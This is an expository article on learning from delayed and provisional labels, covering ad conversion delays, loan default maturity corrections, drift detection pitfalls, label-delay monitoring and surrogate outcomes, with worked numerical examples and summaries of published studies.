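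An exponential delay has no maximum, so analysts choose a follow-up period long enough to miss very few events. To miss no more than 1% of conversions, the company would have to wait 46 days in the faster campaign and 230 days in the slower one, but it doesn't know which campaign it has. Cancer researchers face the same difficulty over longer periods. Maller and colleagues cite a study of US registry data in which the wait needed to identify a cure ranged from 2.6 years for pancreatic cancer to 25.2 years for salivary gland cancer. For breast and thyroid cancer, records from 1973 to 1999 covered too short a period.

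Judging whether follow-up is sufficient by looking at the survival curve is unreliable and can lead to overestimates of the cured share, according to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data* (2024). Maller and Zhou proposed a formal test based on the time between the last recorded event and the end of observation. The test assumes that follow-up is insufficient unless the data provide evidence that it is long enough.

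A fixed horizon makes the task easier, because a lender that wants to know who defaults within seven years doesn't need to know who never defaults. It still needs some loans with seven years of follow-up, or an assumption to replace them.

### Waiting for a fixed window

A company can limit training to clicks older than a fixed window, just as a lender can leave out its newest loans. If the window is shorter than the longest delay, some clicks that will lead to conversions are still labeled as negatives. On the Criteo data, a two-week window would miss 13% of conversions.

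If the data distribution doesn't change, the only drawback of waiting for outcomes is that the most recent examples can't be used yet. In *Learning Classifiers under Delayed Feedback with a Time Window Assumption*, Yasui and Kato (2022) simulated a week of clicks in which a new campaign started each day. When the new campaigns converted at the same rate as the old ones, the fixed window gave better predictions than any of the more elaborate methods they tried. It fell behind when the newer campaigns behaved differently, which is the separate problem of drift.

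### Reweighting the labels

Yasui and colleagues keep the recent clicks and change how much each one counts. In the example, only 39% of eventual conversions have arrived after five days, so each conversion seen by then gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.393 = 2.54. A pending click gets a weight equal to its chance of never converting, which is 0.937. In general,

$$w_{\text{converted}}=\frac{1}{P(\text{already seen}\mid\text{converts},x)},\qquad w_{\text{pending}}=1-P(\text{converts later}\mid\text{pending},x).$$

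After weighting, the roughly 39 conversions out of 1,000 clicks count as 100, and the 961 pending clicks count as 900. The weighted data have the right conversion rate, and a model trained on enough of this data will fit the eventual outcomes.

To estimate the weights, Yasui and colleagues pretend that data collection stopped a week earlier. They take the clicks from before that date and check which of those without a conversion by then converted in the following week. A second model learns from these clicks how likely a conversion is to be missing, given the inputs and the time since the click. The method needs no formula for the delay and can capture the 24-hour cycle. However, it treats the older clicks' labels as final after the extra week, which is too short on the Criteo data, so the weights correct only part of the error.

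They tested the method on seven periods of Criteo data, each with three weeks of training and one day of testing. The average log loss was 0.4076 for a model that counted pending clicks as negatives, 0.3989 for Chapelle's model and 0.3928 for weighting. Fitting Chapelle's model to all seven periods took about 140 hours, compared with 2.1 hours for weighting. The two corrections ranked clicks equally well, so weighting's lower log loss came from more accurate probabilities.

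Yasui and colleagues also ran a two-week live test of weighting on about a million ad displays in another company's system. The weighted model brought 31% more conversions than the uncorrected one, but spending was also 28% higher. The cost per conversion fell by 2%, which could have been chance. The correction therefore seems to have worked mainly by raising bids that had been too low.

Reweighting fails when no case has been followed long enough to show the outcome. At the end of 2026, a lender that opened in 2022 has followed none of its loans for more than five years. If some borrowers default in their sixth or seventh year, the lender's data contain none of those defaults, so there are no cases to weight more heavily. The lender has to use another lender's default curve, assume a shape for the rest of its own, or limit its predictions to the first five years of a loan.

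Weights can also become too large to be useful before they fail completely. Suppose that only one click in 100 has 25 days of follow-up. A conversion that took 25 days then has to stand for 100 such conversions, and one purchase more or less makes a large difference to the estimate. In survival analysis, a standard condition for reliable estimates is that

$$\int \frac{dF(t)}{1-G(t)}$$

is finite, where 1 − G(t) is the share of cases with follow-up longer than t. If each event gets a weight of 1/(1 − G(t)), this integral is the average squared weight, which determines how noisy the estimate is. Maller and colleagues point out that it can't be finite unless follow-up is sufficient in Maller and Zhou's sense.

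### Treating pending cases as unlabelled

A third way to handle pending clicks is to give them no label at all. Positive-unlabelled learning, a method for data in which only some of the positives carry labels, treats every click as a possible negative and then uses the known positives to subtract the error. If π is the share of clicks that convert, the average loss over all clicks is

$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{+}[\ell_{+}]+\mathbb{E}[\ell_{-}]-\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{+}[\ell_{-}].$$

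Here ℓ₊ is the loss when the label is positive, ℓ₋ is the loss when it is negative, and 𝔼₊ is the average over clicks that convert. The last term removes the converting clicks from the pool of negatives. The developer has to estimate that term from the conversions seen so far. Many versions of the method assume that these are a random sample of all conversions, but when outcomes are delayed, they come disproportionately from older clicks and faster buyers.

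*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to video ads at Twitter, where the outcome was a click. Even a five-minute delay in updating the model could badly hurt its performance, so the system recorded each ad as a negative as soon as it appeared and added a second, positive record if a click followed.

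With a true click rate of 10%, 100 ads produce 110 records, of which 10 are positive. A model trained on these records learns the rate b = 10/110, or 9.1%, and the company can recover the true rate with

$$p=\frac{b}{1-b}=\frac{0.0909}{0.9091}=10\%.$$

Ktena and colleagues call this "fake negative calibration". It needs no estimate of the delay, but the calculation holds only after the positive records have arrived, or when traffic is steady enough for late clicks on older ads to make up for the clicks still missing on newer ads.

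In a one-week live test, this calibration raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 54% over the uncorrected model, and a related method that used weights raised it by 55%. Positive-unlabelled learning raised it by 37% but broke down after two days, probably because the subtracted term in its formula grows without limit as the predicted probability for a known positive approaches 1. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering its measured loss without predicting any better.

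On Criteo data, by contrast, Ktena and colleagues found no significant difference between Chapelle's model and the uncorrected one. They took their snapshot at the time of the last recorded click or conversion, so few conversions can have been missing from the training data, leaving little for Chapelle's model to correct.

Yasui and Kato compared all these approaches on seven days of Criteo data. They also proposed a correction that trains on all clicks with their provisional labels. Then, for each older click that was pending at a similar age but converted later, it adds the loss for a positive and subtracts the loss for a negative. The average log losses below come from their daily results (lower is better).

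| Method | Days 54–58 | Days 59–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Pending clicks counted as negatives | 0.398 | 0.311 |
| Fixed window | 0.377 | 0.495 |
| Feedback-shift weighting | 0.374 | 0.175 |
| Pending clicks treated as unlabelled | 0.407 | 0.699 |
| Chapelle's model | 0.398 | 0.286 |
| Yasui and Kato's correction | 0.359 | 0.327 |

Weighting had the lowest average loss over the whole week, but nearly all of its lead came from the last two days. On day 60, even the uncorrected model ranked clicks with an AUC of 0.990, up from 0.864 on day 54. That score is implausibly high for predicting purchases, so something unusual about the data probably affected those two days. On the first five days, weighting did about as well as waiting, and Chapelle's model did no better than ignoring the delay. The case for correcting late labels is strong when many are missing, but these results don't show that any one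 correction is best.

### What silence reveals

The absence of a purchase is evidence that a click won't convert, even before the click has a final label. In the example, the chance of conversion falls from 10% at the time of the click to 0.6% after 30 days without a purchase. It falls because eventual buyers leave the pending group as they purchase, while other users stay in it. By contrast, if a hospital's computer lost one test result in ten at random, a missing result would not be evidence about the patient.

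You can't tell what it means that a click hasn't converted yet unless you know how long conversions usually take. In the slower campaign, half of all clicks eventually convert, after an average of 50 days, so five days without a conversion only lower the chance that a click will convert from 50% to 47.5%.

Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, measures how this evidence affects the number of examples a learner needs. The learner sees a label only if it arrives within a window W. Let Y be the label, X the inputs, and Z everything the learner has seen when the window closes, including silence. With H for entropy, the measure of uncertainty, the share of the uncertainty about the label that the learner has resolved is

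$$\eta(W)=\frac{H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,Z)}{H(Y\mid X)}.$$

The Delay Complexity Dimension is

$$\mathrm{DCD}=\frac{d}{\eta(W)},$$

where d is the VC dimension, the measure of a model family's flexibility. For the faster campaign, η grows much sooner than the number of known conversions:

| Days since the click | Clicks with a known conversion | Uncertainty resolved, η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 7% |
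| 5 | 3.9% | 30% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 52% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 91% |

Gaikwad works out three limiting cases. If every label arrives in time, η is 1 and the dimension is d. If the delay is unrelated to the label, a missing label gives no information about its value, and η equals q, the share of labels that arrive. A learner that sees half the labels then needs about twice as many examples. If the absence of a label completely determines its value, η is again 1, however few labels arrive.

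An outcome that has not arrived can also be more uncertain than it was at the start. Suppose that 90 of 100 borrowers will repay and 10 will default, and that 80 of the good borrowers pay off their loans within a year. The lender then knows 80% of the labels, but half of the 20 remaining borrowers will default, so it is less certain about each of them than it was about a typical borrower on the day of the loan. Here η is only 57%, so the share of known labels overstates what the lender has learned.

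Gaikwad proves a lower bound by constructing hard problems. On these, no method can reliably get within ε of the lowest error rate in its model family with fewer than about

$$\frac{d}{\eta(W)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, leaving out constants. The upper bound, which gives a number of examples that is enough, is weaker in two ways. It depends on q instead of η, so it gives no credit for the extra information in silence. The two bounds match on Gaikwad's hard problems, where both labels are about equally common and η is at most 2.5 times q. In the advertising example, η is nearly eight times q after five days, and whether a learner can exploit that difference fully is an open question.

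The upper bound also assumes an oracle that gives the true probability of a positive label for every silent case, given the inputs and the silence. A learner cannot get these probabilities from its own data, because the silent cases have no labels. The oracle thus supplies much of what the learner is meant to learn. Gaikwad leaves open when real data are enough to estimate these probabilities.

In simulations that supplied the oracle's probabilities, Gaikwad held the share of arriving labels at 50% and varied how much the absence of a label revealed. The dimension fell from 42.0 to 24.3, a factor of 1.73, and the number of examples needed fell by a factor of 1.87. Counting the arriving labels would have predicted no change, so the simulations support η as a better measure than the count when the delay pattern is known.

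Gaikwad estimated that, on the Criteo data, the information available after 12 hours resolved about 45% of the uncertainty about conversion, rising to about 98% after 30 days. These estimates don't take the inputs into account. With short windows, a model that counted pending clicks as negatives had an AUC about two points lower than one trained on the eventual labels, and weighting closed part of the gap. With a 30-day window, there was no gap. This loss in AUC is small compared with the error in the recorded conversion rates, because delays that affect most clicks similarly lower all the predictions without changing their order much.

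When Gaikwad fixed the total at 160 examples, combining labels from two, five or ten sources with different delays did worse than using the best source alone, contrary to what the theory suggested. The fastest source alone delivered 138 labels in time, while ten sources together delivered 84. The combination did better than the best source when each source supplied the same number of examples, but ten sources then provided ten times as much data as one.

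## Telling real change from outcomes that are still to come

Suppose a lender finds at the end of 2026 that 10% of its 2019 borrowers have defaulted but only 2% of its 2025 borrowers have. Lending may have become safer, or the newer borrowers may not have had time to default. These are hard to tell apart because real change appears first in the newest cohorts, which have the least complete outcomes. Corrections for late outcomes use older cases to estimate the missing ones, but methods for tracking drift often discard those older cases.

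### Why more data can make a drift detector worse

Mazzetto and Upfal's adaptive algorithm extends the training window backwards until the older data look noticeably different from the newer data, as does an earlier procedure, Lepski's rule. ADWIN, a widely used drift detector, applies a similar test to a stream of records and drops the older part when its average differs too much from the newer part's. All three methods assume that the labels are final.

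Yin and colleagues show what goes wrong when the labels are provisional. Take three cohorts of 1,000 loans, each with a true default rate of 10%:

| Cohort | Maturity | Defaults so far | Recorded default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 0.2 | 20 | 2% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 60 | 6% |
| Oldest | 1.0 | 100 | 10% |

Borrowers have not changed, but the recorded default rate seems to have fallen by four-fifths. An adaptive window therefore keeps only the youngest cohort and estimates a rate of 2%. Pooling all three cohorts would give 6%, which is still too low but closer to the truth.

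The method would have done better with less data. If each cohort had only 50 loans, we would expect 1, 3 and 5 defaults. Chance could easily explain such small differences, so the method would usually keep all three cohorts and estimate about 6%. With 1,000 loans per cohort, the gap between 2% and 6% is more than four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), so the method drops the older loans.

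Yin and colleagues prove that this failure becomes more certain as the data grow. When there is no drift and the cohorts are large enough, Lepski's rule and ADWIN almost always keep only the youngest cohort, even though every longer window would have given a smaller error. Both methods detect a real difference between the cohorts, but it comes only from their ages. As the sample grew, the typical error of Lepski's rule for the youngest cohort's rate rose to 80% in simulations and 90% on real mortgages.

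### Weighting cohorts by maturity

The remedy is to divide the observed defaults by the number of loans, counting each loan only in proportion to its cohort's maturity. For k cohorts of n loans each, with S_j defaults so far in cohort j and maturity m_j, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{S_1+\dots+S_k}{n\,(m_1+\dots+m_k)}.$$

In the example, this gives 180 ÷ (1,000 × 1.8) = 10%. The youngest cohort counts as 200 loans and the middle one as 600. Insurers have long applied this calculation to all their cohorts, and call it the Cape Cod method.

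Using every cohort is a mistake if the default rate really is changing. Suppose that it rose by one percentage point a year, from 8% in the oldest cohort to 10% in the youngest. The expected numbers of defaults so far would then be 80, 54 and 20. The lender wants the youngest cohort's rate, and its errors, in percentage points, depend on the window:

| Cohorts used | Expected estimate | Error from drift | Typical error from chance | Total |
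|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 10.0% | 0.00 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Youngest two | 9.3% | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| All three | 8.6% | 1.44 | 0.67 | 2.11 |

Using two cohorts gives the smallest total error. If all the labels had been final, using only the newest cohort would have been best, with an error of about 0.95 points. The best window is therefore longer when labels arrive late, because the newest cohort contains so little information.

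Yin and colleagues apply Lepski's rule to the weighted estimates, so that it compares cohorts after correcting for their age. They prove that, if the maturities are known, the error is usually within a modest factor of the best possible. In their simulations, the error fell to 1% as the data grew. On mortgage data it was still 50%, or 28% after adjusting for economic conditions. Correcting for maturity produced most of the improvement on real data, and the choice of window added little.

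The lender must also have the right maturities, because more loans would not correct an error in them. If it believes that the youngest cohort is 25% mature when the true figure is 20%, it will estimate a default rate of 8% from 20 defaults, when it should estimate 10%.

### When cohorts mature at different speeds

Lenders can use older cohorts to estimate what share of a recent cohort's eventual defaults has already occurred. Insurers do something similar when they estimate how much they still owe on recent policies. Their standard method, the chain ladder, measures how much the claims of older cohorts grew from one year to the next and multiplies those growth factors together. If defaults in older cohorts grew fivefold between the second year and the seventh, the lender multiplies a two-year-old cohort's defaults by five to estimate its total by year seven.

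This assumes that every cohort matures at the same speed. Yin and colleagues give an example in which the chain ladder reports change in the wrong direction. Defaults in a reference cohort follow a Weibull curve, a common model of waiting times, and half of all eventual defaults come within five years. A newer cohort goes through the same curve 30% faster but has fewer defaults after seven years. With a seven-year rate of 10% for the reference cohort, the figures are:

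| | Reference cohort | Newer, faster cohort |
|---|---|---|
| True seven-year default rate | 10% | 9% |
| Share of those defaults that come within two years | 23.6% | 28.0% |
| Default rate after two years | 2.36% | 2.52% |
| Chain ladder's estimate of the seven-year rate | 10% | 10.7% |

The true rate fell by 10%, but the chain ladder estimate rose by 7%. With this curve and this difference in speed, any true fall of less than 16% would look like an increase. For a cohort that matures more slowly than the reference, the estimate is too low.

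In principle, a lender can learn a cohort's speed from its early defaults. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a higher default rate moves the curve up, while a faster speed moves it to the left. The lender can tell these changes apart only if the curve bends, and the early part of a Weibull curve is nearly straight. In the example, 37.4% of the reference cohort's defaults in its first two years come in the first year, compared with 38.4% for the faster cohort. A lender with only yearly counts would need roughly 10,000 defaults, from about 400,000 loans, to detect that difference reliably.

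Yin and colleagues calculate how much precision a lender loses by estimating the speed from the cohort itself. After two years of a seven-year horizon, with the same Weibull curve, the standard error of the estimated default rate is 7.6 times as large as it would be if the speed were known. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the lender would need 58 times as much data to make up for this. Both factors depend on how mature the cohort is and on how defaults begin. They are much smaller under some other curves, such as the log-normal, where the first defaults come very slowly and their timing is more informative.

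A recession in 2025 causes a related problem, because it hits the 2020 cohort in its sixth year and the 2025 cohort in its first. If house prices fell in one state and not in another, the lender can estimate the effect of the fall by comparing loans of the same age in the two states. It can't do this for a national shock that nobody measured, so that shock will look like a change in the borrowers.

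### Tests on mortgages, patents, business loans and lawsuits

Yin and colleagues ran backtests on 4.2 million US mortgages made between 1999 and 2019. For each year from 2006 to 2018, they trained models on the outcomes known by the end of that year and predicted the default rates of the six youngest cohorts. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the true rate.

| Labels used in training | Snapshots 2006–2012 | Snapshots 2013–2018 |
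|---|---|---|
| Pending loans counted as good | 66% | 59% |
| Only cohorts with complete labels | 78% | 116% |
| Pending loans unlabelled, with chain-ladder maturities | 49% | 26% |
| Chapelle's model of delayed outcomes | 38% | 23% |
| Eventual outcomes, unavailable at the time | 3% | 3% |

Waiting for complete labels gave worse predictions than ignoring the delay. In the later period, many of the loans with full follow-up had gone through the housing crisis, so a model trained on them predicted far too many defaults. Correcting the recent labels cut the error by more than half after 2012. It helped less during the crisis, when default rates rose tenfold and predictions stayed too low even with corrected labels.

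The researchers also tried to improve on the chain ladder's estimates of whole-cohort rates. They added each loan's exact age, then the effects of economic conditions, and finally a separate speed for each cohort, smoothed towards the speeds of neighbouring older cohorts. They compared this full method with a standard competing-risks hazard model. Such a model estimates the chance that a case still open at a given age will have the event of interest in the next month, and separately the chance that something will rule that event out, such as early repayment. It then adds up the monthly chances to the horizon.

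A second dataset had 1.9 million US patent applications, and the task was to predict the share granted within six years. These are typical errors, again as percentages of the true rate:

| Method | Mortgages, 2006–2012 | Mortgages, 2013–2018 | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events so far | 68% | 55% | 51% |
| Chain ladder | 59% | 35% | 26% |
| Chain ladder with exact ages and outside conditions | 60% | 24% | 13% |
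| Full method, with cohort speeds | 54% | 26% | 17% |
| Competing-risks hazard model | 51% | 17% | 7.5% |

The patent figures in the last three rows come from a corrected analysis. The original used the number of pending applications as an input, and that number partly depends on the outcomes being predicted. On mortgages, the difference between the full method and the hazard model could be due to chance, and the hazard model had more information. On patents, both had the same information, and the hazard model's error was less than half the full method's.

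Patents were a good test of cohort speeds because the patent office's speed changed. Adjusting for speed roughly halved the remaining error in 2014 to 2017, once examiners had been working faster for some time. At the turning point in 2011 and 2012, the adjustment increased the error because the older neighbouring cohorts still had the old speed. When the researchers supplied the actual later conditions, the full method got the direction of change wrong in 8 of 41 cases, compared with 5 for the chain ladder and 2 for the hazard model.

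Yin and colleagues treat many of these comparisons as exploratory because they made them after seeing results. They then registered their hypotheses publicly and tested them on 1.4 million small-business loans and 3.9 million federal civil cases, where the event was a settlement within three years. Correcting the labels for maturity cut the error in predicted cohort rates by 73% for the loans and 91% for the civil cases. This is strong evidence against using uncorrected provisional labels, but they are a weak baseline.

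Cohort speeds gave no significant improvement on either dataset. The hazard model had 38% less error than the full method on the civil cases. On the loans, it had 14% less error in the registered test. However, many of the older payoff dates were placeholders, and with only the real dates it had 15% more error. Adjusting for outside conditions, which had helped on mortgages, made the forecasts worse on both new datasets.

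The correction has mixed effects on drift alarms. On mortgages, it reduced ADWIN's false alarms of a falling default rate from 15 to between 2 and 4, but ADWIN also missed more real changes. On the loans and civil cases, it reduced the total of false and missed alarms by at least 39%. Uncertainty ranges meant to contain the true rate 90% of the time did so for 89% of the loan cohorts but only 77% of the civil-case cohorts.

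These results favour correcting for maturity first, then using a standard hazard model with an effect for each cohort. But a version that predicted defaults loan by loan, without data on economic conditions, had an error of 144% on the later mortgages because the housing crisis had distorted its estimate of how default risk depends on a loan's age. So a lender should backtest even a standard model on its own past cohorts.

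### Labels that are late but final

In other work on delay, a case has no label at all until its final one arrives. There are no false negatives to correct, but the newest labels describe an earlier state of the world. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, compare the delay Δ with the time W that a change takes:

$$\rho=\frac{\Delta}{W}.$$

The ratio ρ is the time labels take to arrive divided by the time the link being learned takes to change. A ρ of 0.25 is classed as safe, 1 as a boundary and 2 as unsafe. If the link between borrowers' traits and default takes three and a half years to change and labels take seven years to arrive, ρ is 2, and the old link is gone before its last labels arrive.

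Awad and Sengar tested 15 methods on artificial streams of 100,000 cases with one change in the middle. Accuracy fell as the delay grew. The change took 10,000 cases in half of the streams and was instant in the rest, so the same delays gave very different values of the ratio ρ. But the type of change had no clear effect on how much accuracy fell, so the experiments don't show that the ratio itself is what matters.

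The harm from delayed outcomes depends on whether changes in the data alter the right answers, so counting the changes doesn't predict it. A drift detector found 45 changes in real records of forest types and 74 in real records of insects. When outcomes arrived late by 1% of the stream's length, several methods lost more than half of their score on the forest data, while scores on the insect data hardly moved.

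Awad and Sengar recovered much of the loss on the artificial streams by rescoring pending cases with the latest model. However, a case's last new score could come just before its true label. A score that late may help a bank that is still holding a suspicious payment, but not a lender that has already paid out the loan.

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how delay affects image models that learn from a stream. On its largest task, working out where a photo was taken, accuracy fell from 20.2% with immediate labels to 11.7% when labels came 100 steps late, where each step brought 128 new photos. Half of that loss came from the first ten steps of delay. On photos of landmarks, accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points over the first ten steps and by only 1.5 more over the next 90. Slightly shortening a long delay may therefore improve accuracy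 very little.

Csaba and colleagues tried 12 existing ways to learn from the newest photos, which are available without labels. Given the same computing power, almost none did better than training on the late labels alone. Their own method uses the new photos to choose which old ones to train on. For each new photo, the model predicts the class, looks up older photos labelled with that class, and trains on the most similar ones. This recovered 87% to 100% of the lost accuracy on the landmark photos, 16% to 33% on the location task, and almost nothing on yearbook portraits. Training on randomly chosen old photos also helped, so part of the gain came from no longer concentrating on the latest labels, which were already out of date. Old examples can replace new ones only while similar photos still have the same labels.

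Banks face a further delay because they must check a new model before using it. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied a transaction system at the bank BGL BNP Paribas, where labels take about 10 days and model approval takes 28. They report that ignoring these delays overstates, by up to 39.86%, how well drift detectors limit the damage from drift. The model's overall score changed much less. With the best retraining schedule, it was 0.591 without delays and 0.587 with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers estimate that a difference of 0.01 affects about 3,000 transactions.

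The delays also changed which detector was best. With the delays, a detector called HDDM-W beat the best fixed schedule while retraining 32 times instead of 136. On a public dataset of electricity prices, never retraining beat every schedule when the total delay was 38 days, but frequent retraining was worthwhile when the delay was 10 days. A backtest that makes each new model available immediately can therefore make the wrong schedule look best, or make retraining look useful when it does harm.

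### Learning when the world changes as fast as labels arrive

If the right choice has changed by the time each round of outcomes arrives, those outcomes are always out of date. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) studies this case in a bandit problem, where a system repeatedly chooses between options and learns only about the ones it picks. In the paper's example, a service that recommends books finds out at once whether a user downloads a book, but only much later whether the user reads it.

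Suppose outcomes take D rounds to arrive and popularity changes every D rounds. By the time the service learns which recommendation was best, a different one is best. More generally, with Γ changes, the delay adds a loss of up to about (Γ + 1)D for any method that ignores the downloads, because the method has to wait for outcomes again after each change.

Vernade and colleagues avoid most of this loss by assuming that only the link between recommendations and early signals changes. The chance of a good outcome after each signal stays fixed. The expected reward from option a at time t is then

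$$\sum_s p_t(s\mid a)\,\theta_s,$$

where p_t(s|a) is the current chance that the option leads to signal s, and θ_s is the fixed chance that the signal leads to a good outcome. The service estimates p_t from recent rounds and θ_s from all past rounds with known outcomes.

For example, suppose users eventually read 50% of the books they download and 10% of those they only save to a list. If 20% of users download book A and 10% save it, its expected reward is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 11%. If 10% download book B and 40% save it, its expected reward is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 9%. When downloads of A fall to 10%, its expected reward drops to 6%, and the service can switch to B without waiting to see how many users read each book.

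With this method, the loss caused by the delay no longer grows with the number of changes. In simulations with 8,000 rounds, three changes and delays of up to 1,000 rounds, the method did better than standard methods that used only the final rewards.

The gain depends on the signals keeping their meaning. Vernade and colleagues tested this by making the reward unrelated to the signal in some rounds. The method still worked when this happened in 10% of rounds. In a test without delays or changes, they raised the share to 30% and arranged the rewards so that the signals favoured the wrong option. The method kept choosing that option, while a standard method that ignored the signals found the right one.

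### Monitoring a model before the labels arrive

Until outcomes arrive, a lender can monitor new applications and the model's predictions for changes. Solozobov tested such a monitor on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset, adding artificial drift and withholding the labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitor detected every drift that changed the inputs but missed every drift that changed only the link between inputs and fraud.

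Some tools also estimate the model's accuracy from its predicted probabilities. If the model gives every approved borrower a 10% chance of default, the tool estimates that one in ten will default. This works only while the predicted probabilities match actual default rates. In the earlier invented example where P(y|x) shifts, the model's predictions stay the same, so the tool would still estimate a 12% default rate when the true rate is 18%.

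Another approach reweights older labelled cases to match the current mix of applicants. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods commonly assume P(y|x) has not changed. They would therefore miss this shift too.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) show in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* that a model can get worse without common input monitors reliably detecting it. They used a survey of technology workers to build a simulator and trained a model to predict who sought treatment for a mental-health condition. They then gradually weakened the link between seeking treatment and the answer to a question about whether the condition interfered with work. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the three kinds of input monitor they tested gave a reliable warning.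 One raised many alarms, but these were unrelated to the size of the drift.

A simple check on precision raised its first alarm after about 10 simulated days when labels were immediate, and after about 17 when they were a week late. It raised none when labels were a month late, but the simulation lasted only about five weeks, so by the end the check had labels for only the first few days. Lafrance and colleagues propose using the simulator before deployment to find which links a model depends on most. In their example, precision fell below 0.70 when the link had weakened by roughly a third. Developers can use such tests to decide which links to monitor, but not to predict whether those links will weaken.

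The most direct solution is to obtain some labels early. *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, by Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), describes a system that picks recent cases at random, pays for their labels and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate. For a single check with n labels, a simple limit that holds with probability 1 − α is

$$\text{error rate in the sample}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

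If 20 of 200 predictions are wrong, the error rate is below about 19% with 95% confidence. With 200 errors in 2,000 predictions, this upper limit falls to about 13%. Lamaakal and colleagues use a wider margin that stays valid when the system checks the error rate repeatedly. If the upper limit is too high, the system passes cases to people instead of relying on the model. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) saves money by requesting labels only when its estimate of accuracy becomes too uncertain.

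Buying labels works when an expert can examine an image or a bank can ask a customer about a payment, but nobody can supply the seven-year outcome of a loan made last month. A lender can instead compare cohorts at the same age, as the CFPB did with credit cards. For example, it could check how many borrowers from 2027 and from earlier years were behind on payments after six months. A higher figure for 2027 could mean either that more borrowers will default or that the same number will default sooner, and six months of payments give the lender little evidence of which.

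## Using early signs in place of long-term outcomes

A lender can also use early payments to compare two ways of treating its borrowers. Suppose it sends payment reminders to a random half of its new borrowers in early 2027. It wants to know how reminders affect default within seven years, but it can't observe that until 2034. By the end of 2027, it can count the missed payments in each half. These would serve as a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. Cancer researchers use tumour size this way, and online companies use the first week's activity.

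A surrogate that predicts an outcome well can still be misleading about a treatment's effect on that outcome. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that received accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although two late-stage trials had conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

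### Prentice's condition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a surrogate must do to replace the true outcome in a trial. If a test finds no difference between the treatments on the surrogate, that must also be a valid test for the true outcome. The main requirement is that, among patients with the same surrogate history, the treatment makes no further difference to the risk. If λ is the death rate at time t, S(t) the surrogate's history up to then and x the treatment, this means

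$$\lambda\big(t\mid S(t),x\big)=\lambda\big(t\mid S(t)\big).$$

When this holds, two treatments that have the same effect on the surrogate must lead to the same death rates. A difference in the surrogate implies a difference in deaths only if the surrogate also affects the risk of death and its effects do not cancel out.

Tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate for survival if one of the drugs being compared has deadly side effects, because patients whose tumours shrank equally then face different risks of death depending on which drug they took. Prentice also considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of deaths in trials of mammography. If "advanced" covers too few tumours, some women outside the category will still die of breast cancer, and screening may change how many. If it covers too many, screening may change how dangerous the tumours in the category are.

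Whether a surrogate is valid therefore depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to be one in a trial of cholesterol drugs, which work differently. Similarly, missed payments might be a reasonable surrogate for judging reminders but a poor one for judging larger loans.

### The surrogate index

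Prentice's definition concerns only whether there is an effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate its size, and they combine several surrogates to do so. Their method needs two datasets. The new experiment contains the treatment W, the surrogates S and background facts X, but not the long-term outcome Y. The older records contain S, X and Y, but need not show who received the treatment. The calculation has three steps:

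1. Use the older records to estimate the average outcome for people with given surrogates and background, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for each person in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

For a randomised experiment with n₁ treated people and n₀ controls, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1}\hat\mu(S_i,X_i)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0}\hat\mu(S_i,X_i).$$

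Suppose that 20% of borrowers without reminders miss a payment in their first six months, compared with 15% of borrowers with reminders. In the older records, half of the borrowers who missed an early payment defaulted within seven years, and 10% of the others did. The index predicts a default rate of 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 10% = 18% without reminders and 16% with them, so reminders seem to prevent two defaults per hundred loans. This is an inference, because nobody in the experiment has a seven-year outcome yet.

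The estimate is correct under three assumptions. In the table, ⊥ means "is independent of", Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment, S(1) and S(0) are the matching surrogates, and G is the dataset the person comes from.

| Assumption | In symbols | For the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded treatment | W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) given X, in the experiment | Chance decided who got reminders |
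| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y given S and X, in the experiment | Among similar borrowers with the same early payments, reminders make no further difference to default |
| Comparability | G ⊥ Y given S and X | Early payments predict default as they did in the older records |

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition with background facts taken into account. It requires that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome pass through the surrogates, and that the surrogates and the outcome share no hidden causes. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions can't be tested with these two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

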